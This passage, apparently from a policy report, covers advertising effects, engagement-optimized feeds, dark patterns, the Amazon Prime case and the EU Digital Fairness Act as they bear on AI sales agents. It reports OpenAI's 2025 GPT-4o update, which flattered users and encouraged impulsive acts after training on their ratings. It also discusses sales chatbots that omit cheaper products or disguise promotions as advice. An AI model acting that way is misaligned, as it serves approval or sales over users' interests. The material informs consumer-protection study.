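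| Outcome | Without ads | With ads |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at which half would give up Facebook for a month | $31.95 | $31.04 |
| Time spent on Facebook | 100 (baseline) | about 91 |

The difference of about 90 cents could be due to chance. The plausible effects of ads range from lowering the value of Facebook by $3.06 a month to raising it by $1.25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that people either don't mind the ads much or get something useful from them, such as discovering products.

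A loss of $3 is small compared with the $31 value of the service but large compared with what the ads earn. Facebook's average revenue was $3.18 per user per month worldwide at the time. The data therefore can't rule out that the annoyance ads cause a typical user is nearly as large as the revenue they bring in. The fall in time spent is statistically clear but harder to interpret. People may have left to visit a shop they liked, or they may have left because the ads were crowding out more interesting posts.

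The experiment also leaves out most of what matters for sales conversations, because it measured how much people valued Facebook, not whether they were glad about what they bought. Someone who overpaid for a coffee machine after seeing an ad and regretted buying it could still value Facebook as much as before. In slides on the study, Collis and colleagues list exposure to irrelevant or overpriced products as one way that badly targeted ads can reduce welfare.

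Withholding ads from one person in 200 doesn't change which products exist, what they cost or what everyone else is buying. If advertising makes people unhappy by raising the standard of living around them, as the European study might suggest, it would also do so to users who see no ads on Facebook. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth was a Meta employee during the research.

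### Whether small effects matter in total

This evidence may mean that advertising has little total effect. A typical television campaign hardly changes a brand's sales, German grocers competed for a fixed amount of business, and Facebook users valued the service about equally with and without ads. If so, the main harm to society is the effort sellers waste on canceling out each other's advertising. According to Cavenaile and colleagues, advertising has cost about 2.2% of US economic output since 1980, nearly as much as research and development.

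But much of that money pays for things people want. Shapiro and colleagues put US television advertising at $66 billion in 2019, and cite research implying that consumers would pay $135 billion a year to keep access to television. Ads in ChatGPT can likewise pay for free use of the chatbot. A shop's own sales agent may help customers, but it doesn't fund a separate service for them.

The other reading is that tiny effects still matter when sellers repeat them often enough. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an online ad costs half a cent to show and each new customer brings $30 in profit, so the ad pays for itself if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. If it reaches 300 million people and wins 50,000 customers who would each have been $60 better off not buying, the loss averages one cent per viewer. No trial would detect that loss, but it totals $3 million. Some of those customers could lose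 far more than $60, as the new smokers did.

Both readings can be right about different products. The evidence for cancellation comes mainly from familiar groceries and household brands, where most people already know what is on offer. Television's effect on smoking shows that persuasion can also draw people into a new habit. Shapiro and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new products, and Lewis and Rao warn that theirs may not apply to new products or small firms. Sales agents will often be selling something the shopper has never bought, from a shop she doesn't know.

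### How conversations differ from advertisements

Elasticities from television advertising are a poor guide to how far one conversation can move a shopper, because a television ad can't respond to the shopper's questions. When the visitor to the coffee machine shop worries about cleaning, the chatbot can explain how to clean the machine or change the subject. In the *Science* study of political persuasion, conversations moved opinion more than written messages did, and in the e-book experiment, active persuasion had a far larger effect than placement.

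Sales conversations reach fewer people than advertising does, but those people are much closer to buying. Lewis and Rao note that a typical American sees 25 to 45 minutes of television commercials a day, mostly while not shopping. In the Javo trial, only about 8% of visitors wrote to the agent. Even if conversations have a much larger effect on each shopper than advertising has on each viewer, their total effect could be larger or smaller.

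Javo's running cost is 6 cents per conversation, which is low enough to make small effects worth pursuing. If half the price of a $520 coffee machine were profit, one extra order in about 4,300 conversations would cover that cost, before any fee to the supplier.

People also usually know when they are watching a commercial. A chatbot can present a promotion as the answer to a request for advice, and most of the e-book readers reported no bias when a chatbot did this. The finding that Facebook's ads did little to reduce the value of the service may not hold for an assistant whose recommendations are for sale, because Facebook's ads appeared among friends' posts without changing what the friends wrote.

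Sellers can also learn much faster which conversations work. Lewis and Rao argue that poor measurement puts little "selective pressure" on advertising, which lets wasteful campaigns survive. Among people who chatted in the Javo trial, about 11.3% converted with Javo and, by its reported lead, about 9.3% with GPT-5.2. For a yes-or-no outcome near 10%, the standard deviation is about 0.30, so with 5,000 people in each group the gap would be

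√(5,000/2) × 0.02/0.30 ≈ 3.3

standard errors from zero. That is as clear as the result of an ad trial with a million people in each group. If the trial's figures are right, a seller could identify and discard a weaker sales agent after 10,000 conversations.

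## Recommender systems: what optimizing for engagement did

Social media companies have spent more than a decade testing and tuning recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see. These systems usually optimize for engagement, meaning actions a company can count, such as clicks, comments and minutes watched. Engagement is a proxy metric for whether people value what they see, and company documents and outside experiments show where the two differ.

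### How a feed ranks posts

For each post it could show, the software behind a feed predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways. In a simple version, it multiplies each probability by a number of points and adds up the results:

score = Σ (points for an action × probability of that action).

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports from internal documents that in 2018 Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction such as "angry" and 30 for a substantial comment. Suppose one of a woman's friends has posted photos of a hike and another has written an angry post about a parking ban:

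| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction | Chance of a substantial comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking photos | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.85 |
| Parking ban | 2% | 10% | 6% | 0.02 + 0.50 + 1.80 = 2.32 |

The software ranks the parking post first, mostly because she might argue in the comments. If someone asked her the next day, she might say that she enjoyed the photos and wished she had stayed out of the argument. But the software doesn't collect that feedback, and if she comments, her comment counts in favor of showing her more posts like that one.

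Facebook also multiplied the points by 0.3 when the people interacting were strangers. The same post from a stranger would score 0.70 and come second, so this rule would protect her from angry strangers but not angry friends.

### YouTube's changing measures

YouTube originally designed its recommendations to increase views, which rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. It explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that people who watch more are probably happier with what they found, and that more watching also brings in more revenue. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's later account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, but total watch time rose.

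Watch time was an imperfect measure too. In the later account, someone who had spent over a decade building the system admitted to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people don't fill in these surveys, so a model predicts how they would have rated the video.

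Even a perfect satisfaction survey would miss some problems. A viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube also has people judge whether videos are accurate, and demotes those that come close to breaking its rules. Likewise, a shopper delighted with a chatbot's false claim about a coffee machine would give the chatbot five stars.

YouTube denies that sensational videos are good for business. It reports that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. This is the company's own figure, but it is evidence that better recommendations don't always reduce engagement.

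### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

By late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting and sharing less. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the company would prioritize posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found in internal documents that the company also wanted to stop the decline in engagement.

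Facebook put the first version together in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what kinds of feedback they found meaningful, but Metz quotes a researcher who noted that the document doesn't mention asking them about the content of posts or comments. A substantial comment earned 30 points whether it was sympathetic or insulting.

The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The documents conflict on time spent, which fell according to tests in August 2018 but rose according to a note from November 2019.

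In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in surveys that the quality of their feeds had declined. That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that the publisher's most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A Facebook researcher then found that articles with more negative comments got more clicks, at BuzzFeed and at 13 other popular publishers and sites.

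Political parties also changed what they posted. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks, and BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so neither is a neutral source. Still, their complaints fit what Facebook's researcher found in the click data.

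Staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the system predicted people would keep resharing. Early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed the boost for posts about civic and health topics. According to a memo by the manager who briefed him, Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the faulty metric that the change was meant to fix.

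Facebook did make other changes. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* recounts a 2019 finding that posts with "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in fall 2020, to zero. Even if all the reactions to the parking post were angry, its score would fall only to 1.82, still more than twice that of the hiking photos, because most of its points come from comments. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a post that Facebook kept updating, reports that by July 2022 the company had also reduced the weight of comments and shares for political posts worldwide. A 2023 update reports that it was giving more weight to user surveys.

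Facebook objected to the way journalists used the documents. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and argued that a company can take research seriously without acting on every proposal. A spokesman added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Clegg's reply doesn't dispute the surveys in which users told Facebook their feeds had become worse.

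### What users say they want to see

Twitter, now X, let people choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used the two feeds to compare what the algorithm selected with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 US users, then asked the users about each tweet in random order.

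The table shows the difference between the engagement feed and the newest-first feed, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement feed also contained more hostility toward readers' political opponents, and reading it made people feel worse about those opponents. But it made them happier as well as angrier, and overall they liked its tweets slightly more. Engagement is therefore a somewhat useful measure of what people want, though it failed for political tweets, where the algorithm favored those that people said they wanted less.

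An A/B test on time spent would not have revealed this. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person had most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make their feeds more one-sided. A platform with more posts to choose from might do better, because the pool in this study was small and half of it came from the engagement algorithm.

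### Whether the harm reached society

The effects of engagement ranking on society are much harder to show. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users by putting the newest posts first, removing reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources or removing political ads. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes, according to the summary in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). In the newest-first experiment, the researchers measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change.

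More recent experiments have found small effects. Stray and colleagues describe one in which Piccardi and others used a browser extension to move polarizing posts down people's X feeds for ten days. The gap between how warmly participants felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In another experiment, Gauthier and others switched X users between the algorithmic and newest-first feeds, which had mixed effects on political opinions and none on hostility between the parties.

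Stray and colleagues ran a longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025, in which a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or feeds altered by one of five new algorithms. One algorithm favored thoughtful or compassionate posts and demoted insulting ones, and another added news from reliable sources.

| Outcome | Average effect of the new algorithms |
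|---|---|
| Gap in warmth toward the two parties | about −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, support for partisan violence | No detectable effect |

The 1.5-point fall in the warmth gap is small, equal to only about 0.03 standard deviations on the researchers' overall index of polarization, although it would undo two and a half years of growth at the recent US rate of about 0.6 points a year. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes, and with that many independent tests there is about a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold. The similar finding by Piccardi and others makes chance a less likely explanation.

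Participants also reported slightly worse experiences with the altered feeds. A feed that is better for politics may be less pleasant to read.

All these experiments changed the feeds of some users and left everyone else's alone, a limitation they share with a trial within one shop. If ranking by engagement led the Polish party to make 80% of its posts negative, a volunteer with a newest-first feed would still see those posts. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because people would then have reason to post different things. Nobody has tested this. The experiments rule out large, quick effects on individual users, but not slower effects that come from changes in what publishers and politicians produce.

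Surveys by Facebook and by independent researchers both found that how much people engage with content can differ from how highly they rate it. Whether this difference made whole countries more hostile or less happy remains disputed.

### Court cases over addictive design

Courts have mostly dealt with a different harm, the effect of social media on children. On 25 March 2026, one day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million in damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and by July both companies were appealing (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

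A much larger case ended in August when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children and had hidden the harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). That is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta also agreed to limit children's daily use, stop sending them notifications during school hours and restrict features such as "like" counts. The same day, the judge approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

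These outcomes don't resolve the scientific dispute. The Los Angeles jury decided what had happened to one person, and the settlement stopped the federal trial before a jury could weigh the evidence. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts rest on a claim of addiction that experts reject. Techdirt also objects on legal grounds, arguing that the verdicts treat editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects.

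The plaintiffs targeted the design, which is the more relevant point for companies that sell through AI conversations. A seller that A/B tests its agent will also have records of which versions it tried, what it knew about them and why it kept the winner.

### A chatbot that learned to please

In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar failure with a chatbot. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

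OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and the company believes the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Williams and colleagues had already produced more extreme behavior by training a model to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users.

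Some expert testers also warned OpenAI before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But none of the company's standard tests measured flattery, and the users in its A/B test liked the new model. OpenAI released the update because of those positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

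The update was available for only a few days, and OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people it harmed. The episode is strong evidence that optimizing for user approval can make a chatbot worse without anyone intending it. It also shows how quickly a company can respond when the fault is obvious in ordinary conversations and the fix costs it little. If a sales agent left out a cheaper machine, the omission would be harder to notice, and correcting it would reduce sales.

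### How conversion differs from engagement

Conversion is a better proxy than engagement for what people want in two ways. A purchase costs money, so it is stronger evidence of what someone wants than a click is. A shopper who regrets buying a coffee machine may also correct that evidence by returning it or complaining, whereas someone who regrets an hour of scrolling can't get the hour back and has nowhere to report the regret.

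But mistakes also do more harm in sales than in a feed. Someone who gets a bad video loses a few minutes and can skip the next one, while someone who buys the wrong $520 coffee machine may keep it for years and never find out that another would have suited her better. A feed can also learn from dozens of reactions in one sitting, while a coffee machine shop may get one order from a customer in a decade.

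A seller could improve its measure step by step, as YouTube did. Suppose the coffee machine shop tests two versions of its agent on 10,000 visitors each:

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 360 | 330 |
| Orders not returned | 306 (15% returned) | 317 (4% returned) |
| Machines kept and rated worth the price after six months | 214 (70% of those kept) | 269 (85% of those kept) |

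Version A gets more orders, but version B does better on every other measure. The last measure is the most informative, but it takes six months, and the shop may have changed its agent several times by then. YouTube had too few survey answers, so it predicted the missing ones. A large retail platform could do the same with later ratings, but a small shop would have too few ratings to base predictions on.

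Returns can also become a faulty target, because an agent rewarded for a low return rate may simply make refunds harder to obtain.

Another risk is that merchants may change their descriptions, prices and products to suit a platform assistant that favors whatever sells, as publishers and political parties changed their posts to suit Facebook. Testing a new version of the assistant on half the platform's shoppers wouldn't show its full effect, because both halves would be choosing from the same merchants' products.

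## Dark patterns: prevalence, measured effects and enforcement

Online shops were testing which page designs sold more long before they had chatbots. This testing helped spread dark patterns, which are interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term in 2010. Common examples are a countdown timer that restarts when the page reloads, a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to the basket, and a cancellation process that makes customers confirm their choice repeatedly. If a low-stock warning increases sales, a shop has a reason to keep it even when the warehouse is full.

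### How common they are

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues wrote software that visited about 11,000 shopping sites, added products to the basket and went as far as the checkout. It found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites (11.1%). At least 183 sites used deceptive ones, such as countdown timers that reached zero without the offer ending. The software analyzed only text, so the true share was almost certainly higher.

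"Dark Patterns at Scale" also found 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, two of which openly advertised features for showing deceptive messages. A small shop can therefore use tested dark patterns even if it has too few visitors to run its own tests. A supplier can learn what sells on one client's site and install it on hundreds of others, and a supplier of AI sales agents could do the same.

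Regulators who checked sites by hand found higher shares. In a sweep that the European Commission reported in January 2023, officials looked for three dark patterns in 399 online shops. A year later, the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN), a group of national authorities, checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. The highest figure comes from a 2022 study for the Commission, which the European consumer organization BEUC cites in its press release *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*.

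| Check | Sites examined | Share with at least one dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues, 2019 | About 11,000 shopping sites, text only | 11.1% |
| European sweep, 2023 | 399 shops, three patterns only | 37% |
| ICPEN sweep, 2024 | 642 subscription sites and apps | 75.7% |
| Commission study, 2022 | The most popular sites and apps in the EU | 97% |

These figures don't show a trend, because the checks covered different kinds of sites and used different definitions. They also count a site with one pre-ticked newsletter box the same as a site with a false stock warning on every page. To measure how much harm the designs do, researchers have to test what people choose when they encounter them.

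### Mild and aggressive designs

The best-known measurement comes from Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). The researchers told 1,762 US adults at the end of a survey that they had been signed up for a data-protection plan, free for six months and then subject to a monthly fee. Participants believed the offer was real and could decline it.

One group saw two plain buttons, one to accept and one to decline. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who chose "Other options" had to state that they did not want to protect their data and then give a reason. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people couldn't skip for several seconds, followed by a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline.

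| Version | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain buttons | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Raising the monthly price from $2.99 to $8.99 didn't significantly change how many people accepted, which suggests that many of them weren't weighing the plan's cost against its benefits.

The aggressive version made people angry, and more of them abandoned the survey. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without a comparable backlash, and it worked significantly better on less educated participants. A company that tested only for sign-ups would choose the aggressive version. If it also tracked complaints, it might choose the mild one, which would protect its reputation but leave the people most easily misled paying for the plan.

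In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and putting obstacles in the way worked best. Loaded language and claims about other buyers worked moderately well, while pressure to act at once had no detectable effect. A shop that runs careful A/B tests might therefore drop a false midnight deadline and keep a less conspicuous tactic.

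The experiments didn't charge anyone, so they can't show how many people would have canceled before the first payment. The plan was also unfamiliar and of doubtful value, which probably made people easier to sway than they would be when buying their usual coffee.

### The Amazon Prime case

In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime, its $14.99-a-month delivery and video subscription. The complaint described a checkout that repeatedly offered Prime and made the option to buy without it harder to find. In some cases, the button that completed an order also started a subscription without clearly saying so. To cancel online, a member had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process Amazon internally called Iliad, after Homer's epic about the Trojan War.

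Business Insider reported in 2022, based on internal documents, that Prime cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017 after Amazon introduced the multi-page cancellation process. The figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from members who gave up partway through, since cancellations would also fall if members liked Prime more.

According to the FTC, other internal records showed that Amazon employees told executives people were subscribing without meaning to, and that executives slowed or rejected clearer designs because they hurt the company's results. One internal comment called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world", and another called unwanted sign-ups "an unspoken cancer". Because of these documents, the dispute concerned what Amazon knew as well as its web design.

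The FTC relied on two laws. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), passed in 2010, covers online subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. It requires sellers to disclose the main terms before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

ROSCA mattered because it lets the FTC seek refunds in court. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC can't go straight to court for refunds under the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices alone. ROSCA also allows civil penalties if the FTC shows that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law. A chatbot that manipulates someone into a single purchase may fall outside ROSCA, so the FTC could find it harder to recover that buyer's money than a subscriber's.

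On 17 September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Other questions went to a jury, but Amazon settled on 25 September, days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. The evidence about the checkout and Iliad supports a strong case against Amazon, but the jury never reached a verdict on it.

Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. It had to automatically refund up to $51 to people who had joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any year. Low use was taken as a sign that someone hadn't wanted the subscription. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the terms plainly and make canceling as easy as joining.

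The settlement is large for a consumer case but may not exceed what Amazon gained. If 35 million people had each paid $14.99 a month for five unwanted months, they would have paid $2.6 billion in total. Some paid for fewer months and others for years, so the actual total could be well above or below the settlement.

Simplifying cancellation was not technically difficult. In 2022, after pressure from European authorities, Amazon agreed to let EU members cancel in two clicks. It kept the longer process for US members until April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

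### Rules for canceling subscriptions

In October 2024, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required sellers to make canceling almost every kind of recurring subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, six days before most of it was due to take effect.

The court objected to how the FTC made the rule and did not decide whether the rule was a good idea. When a rule will affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, the FTC must first publish an analysis of its costs and of the alternatives. The FTC had initially estimated a smaller effect and skipped this step. An administrative judge later found that the costs would pass $100 million unless each of about 106,000 businesses needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help, or about $940 per business.

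The FTC's 2024 rule is not in effect, so the agency still has to sue companies one at a time under ROSCA, as it did with Amazon. The FTC took the first steps toward a replacement rule in early 2026. Meanwhile, some states enforce their own cancellation laws.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would go further on free trials. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a trial couldn't turn into a paid plan unless the customer actively agreed to the plan, and customers could cancel online in a few clicks. Sellers would also have to send reminders before renewals and let customers reach a human.

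Suppose 100 people start a free trial of a €15 monthly coffee plan. Of these, 30 want to continue and another 40 forget to cancel. The seller collects €1,050 in the first paid month if the plan renews automatically, but €450 if customers must actively accept it. The €600 difference comes from the 40 people who forgot to cancel and had not decided to buy.

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, pointed out in comments collected in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that the trial rule doesn't cover trials that cost a token sum, such as €1. The coffee company could therefore charge €1 and keep the old default.

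### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published as a proposal on 11 November, would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation. Each of the 27 member states had to write the directive into its own law, whereas the regulation would apply directly. It would cover every trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based.

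Article 10 would ban interfaces that operate "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU's Digital Services Act already contains similar words, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices governed by the 2005 directive. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a single shop, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An authority wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate customers, because the test is the design's likely effect.

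The general ban would be accompanied by a blacklist of 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The ten include false impressions of scarcity and designs that present refusal as the wrong choice. An authority would only have to show that a trader used a listed practice. For other practices, it would also have to show that the design was likely to manipulate people or distort their decisions.

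Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often already banned deceptive designs, but they spread anyway because regulators had to build a complicated case each time. The Commission could add new patterns to the list without a new law, which would help it keep up with sellers that test new designs every week.

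The Commission could also investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. At present it can only coordinate national authorities, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). For a company with Amazon's 2024 revenue of $638 billion, the maximum fine would be about $38 billion, or 15 times the Prime settlement. In coordinated cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries concerned.

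None of this is in force. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it becomes law. According to Busch and colleagues' overview, the whole Act would bind companies by 2030 at the latest.

### What it would require of AI agents

Articles 26 and 27 cover software that can make decisions with legal effect for its user, such as concluding a contract. That would include a buying agent that orders coffee beans, but probably not a sales agent that only recommends a machine and leaves the shopper to check out. Article 10 and the bans on misleading and aggressive practices could still apply to what the sales agent tells the shopper.

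When someone first uses an agent of this kind, its provider would have to offer three settings, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The user could confirm every contract, confirm only some (for example, those above a certain price), or let the agent buy without asking, and could change the setting at any time.

Under the strictest rule, if the provider receives money for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the user chose. Suppose a woman lets her agent reorder coffee beans for up to €20 without asking. The agent can do this if its provider earns only subscription fees, but it has to ask her each time if the provider earns a 5% commission from the roaster.

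In the article, lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry describe this as making autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". This gives providers a commercial reason to refuse commissions, because an agent that keeps interrupting is less useful. Dolejš reports that Busch, whose research the Commission's impact assessment cites, says the aim is to keep agents from becoming "double agents".

Article 26's protection for people who do see the request is less certain, since labels and disclosures did little to improve choices in the experiments with shoppers. Someone who has approved many routine orders may approve the next one without reading it. Article 26 also excludes financial services, where the experiment with index funds produced the clearest evidence that a chatbot can steer people to a worse product.

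### Where the €13.7 billion comes from

The Commission estimates that its proposals could prevent up to €13.7 billion a year in consumer detriment, meaning the money, time and other losses that unfair practices cause consumers. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. Xinhua reports that the figure covers both the Act and the reform of enforcement, and Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it includes the value of lost time.

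Economists usually build such estimates from surveys. In simplified form, the yearly detriment is

N × p × (L − R + w × h),

where N is the number of consumers, p is the share who had a problem, L is the average sum they lost, R is what they got back, h is the number of hours they spent on it and w is the value of an hour. The preventable part is this total multiplied by the share of problems that new rules would stop.

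In an invented example, 20% of 100 million shoppers have a problem. Each loses €40, gets €5 back and spends two hours dealing with the problem, with an hour valued at €15. The total detriment is 20 million × €65, or €1.3 billion, of which €600 million is time. If new rules stop half of the problems, the preventable detriment is €650 million. Valuing an hour at €10 would lower that figure to €550 million, even though the shoppers' losses of money and time would be the same.

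The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law put the financial harm from online problems at at least €7.9 billion a year, excluding lost time. The new figure is larger even though it covers only the harm the proposals would prevent. Lost time probably accounts for part of the difference, so the increase isn't evidence that harm is growing.

Some consumer detriment is a transfer to sellers, such as the €15 a seller collects for a forgotten coffee plan, so a country's total losses are smaller than its consumer detriment. The hour someone spends looking for the cancel button counts toward those losses because nobody gains from it.

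Surveys also miss losses that people don't notice. Customers remember struggling with a cancellation page, but they can't report that a chatbot left out a cheaper product if they never knew about it. If selling moves from web pages to conversations, the losses measured by surveys could fall while actual losses rise.

### Objections from both sides

Consumer advocates mostly object that the proposal leaves too much for people to do. For features that encourage excessive use, such as endless scrolling and certain AI interactions, companies would have to provide an off switch but could leave the features on by default. The Commission considered turning them off for everyone but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted the features to be opt-in.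 Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't represent the public.

According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears a new version of the cookie banner. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, answered that many adults like some of these features, such as an app's count of how many days in a row they have exercised.

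In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's power to update the list of digital practices but argue that this power should cover the whole blacklist. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points to a gap in the rules on personalized advertising. The impact assessment favored a general ban on ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal bans only profiling of minors and profiling based on sensitive data such as health. Advertisers could still target people because their browsing suggests they are lonely or short of money.

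Business critics had raised other concerns before the text appeared. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reported fears that the Act would duplicate existing rules. According to an economic commentary published by Mondaq, a design can reflect a real conflict between the needs of customers and companies, so authorities should weigh its overall effect. For instance, a retention page that offers a lower price delays people who want to leave but benefits those who take the offer. In draft conclusions of the Council of the EU from February 2026, national governments welcomed the plan but asked the Commission to avoid undue bureaucracy.

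According to an article carried by Euronews (2025), limits on personalized advertising would raise costs for small firms. The article cited studies crediting such advertising with at least €100 billion in additional sales for EU businesses. If most of those sales would otherwise have gone to other European shops, EU businesses as a whole would lose far less than that from restrictions on the ads. The argument about small firms is stronger, because a new, unknown shop has few other cheap ways to find customers.

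### Who is liable for what an agent does

In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a man that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

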